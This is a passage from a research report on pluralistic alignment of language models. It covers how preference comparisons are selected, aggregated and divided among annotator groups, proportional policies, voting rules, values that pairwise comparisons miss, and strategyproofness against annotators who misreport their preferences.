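With p = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, this is 0.65, so asking the person is probably worthwhile. With p = μ = 0.9, it is only 0.09.

WAPA multiplies this expected improvement by two weights. The first gives a chosen group a fixed priority, and the second is higher for people whose preferences the data currently represent poorly. WAPA then selects the comparison with the highest result, updates the second weight for the person it belongs to, and repeats until the budget runs out. Ding and colleagues prove that this procedure makes the best selection according to the estimates.

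The WAPA experiments used artificial people with written profiles, and real labels were available for 20% of comparisons. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting data for one collection of profiles, measured as 100% minus the average squared error. The priority group is a random 10% of people.

| Selection | Everyone | Worst-represented 10% | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No real labels | 81.9% | 77.1% | 81.0% |
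| Random | 85.5% | 81.8% | 84.9% |
| WAPA, equal weights | 90.4% | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| WAPA, extra weight for the priority group and the poorly represented | 90.2% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Both versions of WAPA dominate random selection on these measures. Neither version dominates the other, because extra weight raises the priority group's result by 4 points but slightly lowers everyone else's.

Ding and colleagues then trained policies on the data. With real labels for 20% of comparisons, the second version of WAPA produced 75–86% of the average improvement in preference prediction that real labels for every comparison would have produced, while the best alternative produced 50–59%. The choice of weights barely affected the trained policies. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues varied the weights, each measure changed by at most 0.13 points, whereas WAPA beat random selection by at least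 0.37 points. A developer can therefore decide whose preferences the data represent accurately without much effect on who benefits from the policy.

The use of simulated people is another reason for caution. When Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with simulated participants, the simulation ranked the models correctly overall but predicted individual judgements much less reliably than people's own repeated answers did.

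WAPA can also overlook a hidden group if every model mispredicts its choices in the same way. Suppose all the models give a choice a probability of 0.9, but members of the group would make that choice only 10% of the time. The estimated error is 0.09, while the true error is 0.73. Because the group appears well represented, WAPA gives little priority to querying its members.

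## What Pareto optimality leaves undecided about representing different values

A policy can be Pareto optimal and still give one group nothing, as a policy that always answers A does to the C-first group. Pareto optimality doesn't settle how to divide benefits between groups, whether everyone should get the same policy, or which groups count. Using it to judge policies trained on comparisons also assumes that the comparisons express what people value, which may be false because the questions leave something out or annotators have a reason to lie.

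### Dividing the benefits

One view is that a developer should aim only for Pareto optimality and leave the people affected, or their representatives, to decide how to divide the benefits. If one policy dominates another, no group has a reason to object to the switch, and nobody has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. Stronger standards such as max-min require weighing gains against losses, and their results can depend on the arbitrary zero or unit of each group's rewards.

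A developer has to deploy some policy, so training divides the benefits among annotator groups whether or not anyone has thought about how. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang et al., 2025) considers two answers with almost equal support. Without a KL penalty, both the pooled reward model and Nash learning produce a policy that always gives the slightly more popular answer. If support for an answer rises from 49% to 51%, the policy goes from never giving it to always giving it, and the policies before and after the change are both Pareto optimal.

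Pareto optimality can also mislead a developer choosing between two policies. Always answering A is Pareto optimal and always answering D isn't, but someone who cares about the worse-off group would prefer D, which is worth 0.3 to each group.

Kim and colleagues propose a standard of proportionality. If a share w of annotators rank an answer first, the policy must give that answer with probability at least αw, where α is between 0 and 1. Random dictatorship, which picks an annotator at random and gives that person's favourite answer, achieves α = 1. But a developer can't compute this rule from comparisons of two answers, which don't show how many people rank each answer first.

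An answer's lowest win rate is an upper limit on the share of annotators who rank it first, because everyone who ranks it first also prefers it to each alternative. Kim and colleagues give each answer a probability proportional to this limit. With two answers and a 51–49 split, the policy gives one answer 51% of the time and the other 49%, exactly in proportion to the annotators' preferences.

With three answers, the missing information limits what any method can guarantee. Suppose every comparison splits evenly. Half of the annotators may rank A first and half C, or half B and half C, or half A and half B, and the comparison data would be the same in each case. Any policy gives at least one answer a probability of one third or less, and in two of these three populations half of the annotators rank that answer first. No method can therefore guarantee more than α = 2/3. Kim and colleagues'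 method reaches this limit by giving each answer a probability of one third.

Proportionality can conflict with Pareto optimality in group values. Suppose half the annotators rank A first and C last, the other half rank them the opposite way, and B is everyone's middle choice, worth 0.6. Always answering B is better for both groups than the method's even split among the three answers, which is worth 0.53 to each group, and better than a proportional coin toss between A and C. The method never gives an answer when everyone prefers the same alternative to it, but it counts only first choices, so it gives no credit for a good compromise.

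It also loses some majority support. Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 60% of comparisons, against 78% for the pooled reward model, but every film got at least 49% of its proportional share. Under the pooled model, at least one group's favourite got nothing. An adjustable parameter moves the policy between proportionality and majority support. No setting can fully achieve both, because a rule that always picks the answer a majority prefers to every other must give a 49% minority's favourite zero probability.

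### One policy, a menu or one for each person

Proportionality by lottery is only one way to represent disagreement. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three:

- Overton pluralism: the system presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
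- Steerable pluralism: the system faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies.
- Distributional pluralism: the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, illustrate Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton answer would set out the cases for expanding them broadly, expanding them with exemptions, and keeping current access. A steerable system told to prioritise people with limited mobility would answer according to that priority. If 50%, 30% and 20% of the public held the three views, a distributional system would give the corresponding answers at those rates.

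Overton and distributional pluralism can each use one collective policy. An Overton answer is another option, to which each group assigns its own value, and it may be a good compromise when people want to understand an issue. It helps less when the system has to act, since a robot handing over a cup must choose one side. Someone also has to decide which views are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly drawn Overton window produces false balance, and suggest stating how much support each view has.

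The earlier system *Modular Pluralism* consulted separate models of different communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to present several perspectives. But a range of perspectives may omit a minority's view. Wu and Bodhwani found only four works on Overton pluralism that met their criteria for evidence about real people, and all four used a whole population as the reference, without checking countries or subgroups separately.

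Distributional pluralism suits simulations of public opinion better than advice, because a user who asks once gets a single view chosen at random. Sorensen and colleagues add that a distributionally pluralistic model repeats harmful views as often as people hold them, and that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

A menu of policies, or one policy per person, relies on steering. The case for steering is strong when the benefits go mostly to the user. As the earlier example showed, giving A to the A-first group and C to the C-first group can serve both groups better than any shared policy. A menu also lets users choose openly and lets a developer inspect every policy. Personal policies can fit people who aren't suited by anything on the menu, but they require some information about each person.

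One objection to personalisation is that if a user most values answers that confirm a prejudice, a policy that supplies them is optimal by that user's own rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that some researchers want to limit personalisation, and that it may narrow what people read and reinforce their existing views. Sorensen and colleagues favour customisation within guardrails, but someone must set the guardrails, which is much the same task as deciding which answers are reasonable.

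One person's policy can also affect other people. Suppose B is worth 0.5 to both groups, and each group loses 0.6 when the other receives its own favourite answer, perhaps because that answer encourages hostility towards the group that loses (own example). The table gives the value to the A-first group, then to the C-first group.

| | C-first group receives C | C-first group receives B |
|---|---|---|
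| A-first group receives A | (0.4, 0.4) | (1, −0.1) |
| A-first group receives B | (−0.1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Each group is better off receiving its own favourite answer, whatever the other group receives, but both would be better off still if everyone received B. A developer who asks people only about the answers they receive themselves would miss this and give each group its favourite.

Counting every such loss would also be a mistake. If the C-first group merely disapproves of what others read, counting that disapproval in the group values lets it restrict other people's choices. Group values don't show whether a loss comes from injury or disapproval, so the developer has to distinguish the two before calculating the values.

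Personalisation is therefore easiest to defend for things like tone, length or which side a robot hands over a cup from. Its benefits are less certain for contested public questions, particularly because the personalised model in the PRISM follow-up was only slightly better than the pooled one.

### Who counts as a group, and who decides

Any of these approaches can appear to work for a population while failing the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani describe two groups of equal size, one in which 80% prefer an answer and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts that 50% of the whole population prefers the answer, but its prediction for each group is off by 60 percentage points. The choice of groups also changes which policies count as Pareto optimal, as the earlier results on merging and splitting showed.

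Clusters inferred from comparisons group people by their preferences, without assuming that people of the same age or religion agree, and they can reveal divisions that nobody anticipated. But the number of clusters can depend on the method, and people who supplied no comparisons are left out. Members also don't know which cluster they belong to, so nobody can speak or complain on its behalf.

Demographic groups are easier to check from outside, and a developer can compare their shares in the data with a census. The public may also want to know whether a system serves women and men equally well, even if gender barely predicts preferences. Wu and Bodhwani recommend using demographic labels to define and audit a population without assuming that each group has one viewpoint. Dividing people more finely soon leaves too few in each group for a precise estimate. If 1,500 people fall evenly into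 40 combinations of age, gender and religion, each has about 37 members, and an estimate of opinion in one combination has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points (own example).

A developer can also name the stakeholders in advance, such as the patients and doctors who will use a medical system. The list can include people missing from the data, like the students who need the Pell Grant. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats organisations as the groups, with the goal that a model adopts each organisation's own policy. In one of its domains, models made about equally accurate decisions even though they differed greatly in how well they followed an organisation's reasoning. Stakeholders who check only the decisions might therefore not notice that a model applies someone else's values. Whoever writes the list can also leave people out, and groups with little influence are the most likely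 to be missing.

Someone needs to be responsible for these choices. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, note that developers often leave the rule for combining preferences implicit and unexamined. Freedman proposes making the rule explicit. In this proposal, a jury of reward models, each fitted to one person, ranks candidate answers, and a published voting rule selects the winner. Others can then inspect and debate both the jury and the rule.

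The choice of voting rule can change which answer wins. Suppose four jurors rank three answers A, B, C, three rank them C, B, A, and two rank them B, C, A (own example). A wins under plurality voting because it has the most first places. Instant-runoff voting, which Freedman mainly uses, eliminates B because it has the fewest first places, and C then beats A by five to four. The Copeland rule chooses B, which beats each of the others in a majority vote. All three results are Pareto optimal, because each answer is the sole favourite of some jurors.

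Freedman also wants the jury to change over time. If researchers had built a widely used AI system in 1956 and aligned it with their own values, it could have held back later moral change. In Freedman's method, new people periodically answer a small selection of the original questions and join the pool of jurors. This protects future people only if someone keeps updating the pool.

### Values that comparisons can't express

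The disagreements discussed so far have been between people. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who each have several priorities. Some of these priorities concern a system's behaviour as a whole, so no single output can satisfy or violate them.

In their main example, a system allocates two equally valuable goods, one at a time, between two recipients, Ann and Ben (names added here). An annotator cares mostly about equality but also slightly favours Ann, who is family. The table gives equality a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1.

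| Allocation | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both goods to Ann | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One good each | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both goods to Ben | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The annotator is then asked who should get the first good. Equality favours Ann if the second good goes to Ben, and favours Ben by the same amount if it goes to Ann. Because the question doesn't mention the second good, these two considerations cancel out and only family remains. The annotator chooses Ann, and chooses her again when asked about the second good. A reward model fitted to these choices gives both goods to Ann, for a total of 0.10 when 0.95 was available.

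More comparisons don't help when a priority cancels out in this way on every question. Flanigan and Si prove that any weight on that priority from 0 up to (but not including) 1 is consistent with the same comparisons. The remaining priorities keep their relative strengths at any such weight, and the learner can't distinguish a weaker overall signal from noisier choices.

Other priorities affect the comparisons, but in a misleading way. Suppose the annotator wants Ann to get 55% of the goods and Ben 45%, and measures failure by the squared distance from those targets. Giving Ann a good when Ben has the other reduces the squared distance by 0.6, while giving Ben a good when Ann has the other reduces it by 0.4. If the annotator averages over the two cases, each comparison favours Ann, and the learned rule gives her all the goods rather than 55%.

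The proof assumes that people give equal weight to every way the system might behave elsewhere. Someone who guesses that Ben will get the second good would answer differently. The question could state what happens to the second good, but that becomes impractical when a system makes thousands of decisions.

Group values, as defined so far, average a reward for each answer over prompts, so they can't capture preferences about the answers as a whole. A person who wants a chatbot to be politically balanced overall can't express this as a reward for each answer, because whether they would welcome another left-leaning answer depends on the chatbot's other answers. A policy could therefore be Pareto optimal in group values and still violate a priority that every annotator shares.

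Even when priorities apply to single outputs, forced choices hide conflict between them. Someone choosing between saving their mother and saving a thousand strangers may have no settled answer, which is different from not caring. Flanigan and Si examined interviews with 20 people about who should receive a kidney, each covering three comparisons, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their priorities.

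Flanigan and Si suggest asking people directly for their priorities and using those priorities to interpret their comparisons. This could recover a concern for equality that is lost in the comparisons. But people find it hard to specify what they want, and a stated priority such as "treat people fairly" can be formalized in several reasonable ways.

### Annotators who misreport

Annotators may also deliberately misreport their preferences to influence the policy. Borda count rewards this because an answer's score depends on its comparisons with every alternative. An annotator who favors one answer can therefore lower a strong rival's score by claiming to prefer a weak answer to that rival.

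Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, A, C (my own example). The 40% then pretend to rank A last.

| Reports | Borda count of A | Borda count of B | Borda count of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.17 |
| The 40% report B, C, A | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.30 |

The lie lowers A's score and makes B the winner, although most annotators prefer A. It also hides everyone's preference for A over C, so a test based on unanimous comparisons would no longer detect a policy that favours C over A.

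Annotators still have an incentive to misreport their preferences when the system knows who made each comparison. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators and two answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each annotator, and the second is worth 0.75 to the first annotator and nothing to the other. A system that maximises the average reward chooses the first answer. If the first annotator falsely reports that this answer is worth nothing to them, its reported total falls to 0.5, below the second answer's 0.75, and the system switches to the second answer. They show that Zhong and colleagues' method and max-min training can both be manipulated this way.

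A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/k of the highest possible average reward. Their proof uses the result from voting theory that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed annotator, choose between two fixed answers, or pick at random among rules of these kinds.

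Following one annotator can greatly lower the average value across all annotators. In an example made up for this report, ten annotators each have a different favourite answer worth 1, share a second choice worth 0.95, and value everything else at zero. Choosing one annotator's favourite gives an average of 0.1, while choosing the shared second choice gives 0.95. A rule limited to two fixed answers could select the second choice only if it was one of them.

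Following one annotator is still Pareto optimal here, because any other answer would be worse for that person. Random dictatorship is strategyproof and spreads the benefits proportionally, but it gives every annotator an expected 0.1, so the shared second choice dominates it. Strategyproofness, proportionality and Pareto optimality can therefore conflict even when the developer knows every annotator's ranking.

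Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid their impossibility result by assuming that rewards are linear and that a policy can adjust each feature of its answers independently. Their method estimates every annotator's weights and uses the median weight for each feature. An annotator whose true weight is above the median can't move the median by exaggerating, and reporting a weight below the median can only move it away from their true weight. Because the weights are estimated, some incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each annotator makes more comparisons.

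The policy also provably approaches the best average reward as the numbers of annotators and comparisons grow. The proof relies on the median being close to the average, which is reasonable when people's weights are spread symmetrically but not when a minority has a great need. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant raises the average reward but lowers the median user's reward, so the chatbot would leave it out.

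Kim and colleagues' proportional method limits manipulation but doesn't eliminate it. A group that makes up a share w of annotators can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. The limit is loose for small groups, at 55% for a group of 10%, but the gains in the film experiment were much smaller. Misreporting raised the probability of a group's favourite film by an average of 6.1 percentage points under the pooled reward model, 1.2 under Nash learning and 0.09 under one version of the proportional method.

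Such measurements depend on how well researchers search for profitable lies. An and Du describe the same problem in auctions run by neural networks, where a weak search can make a system look truthful by missing lies that a better search would find.
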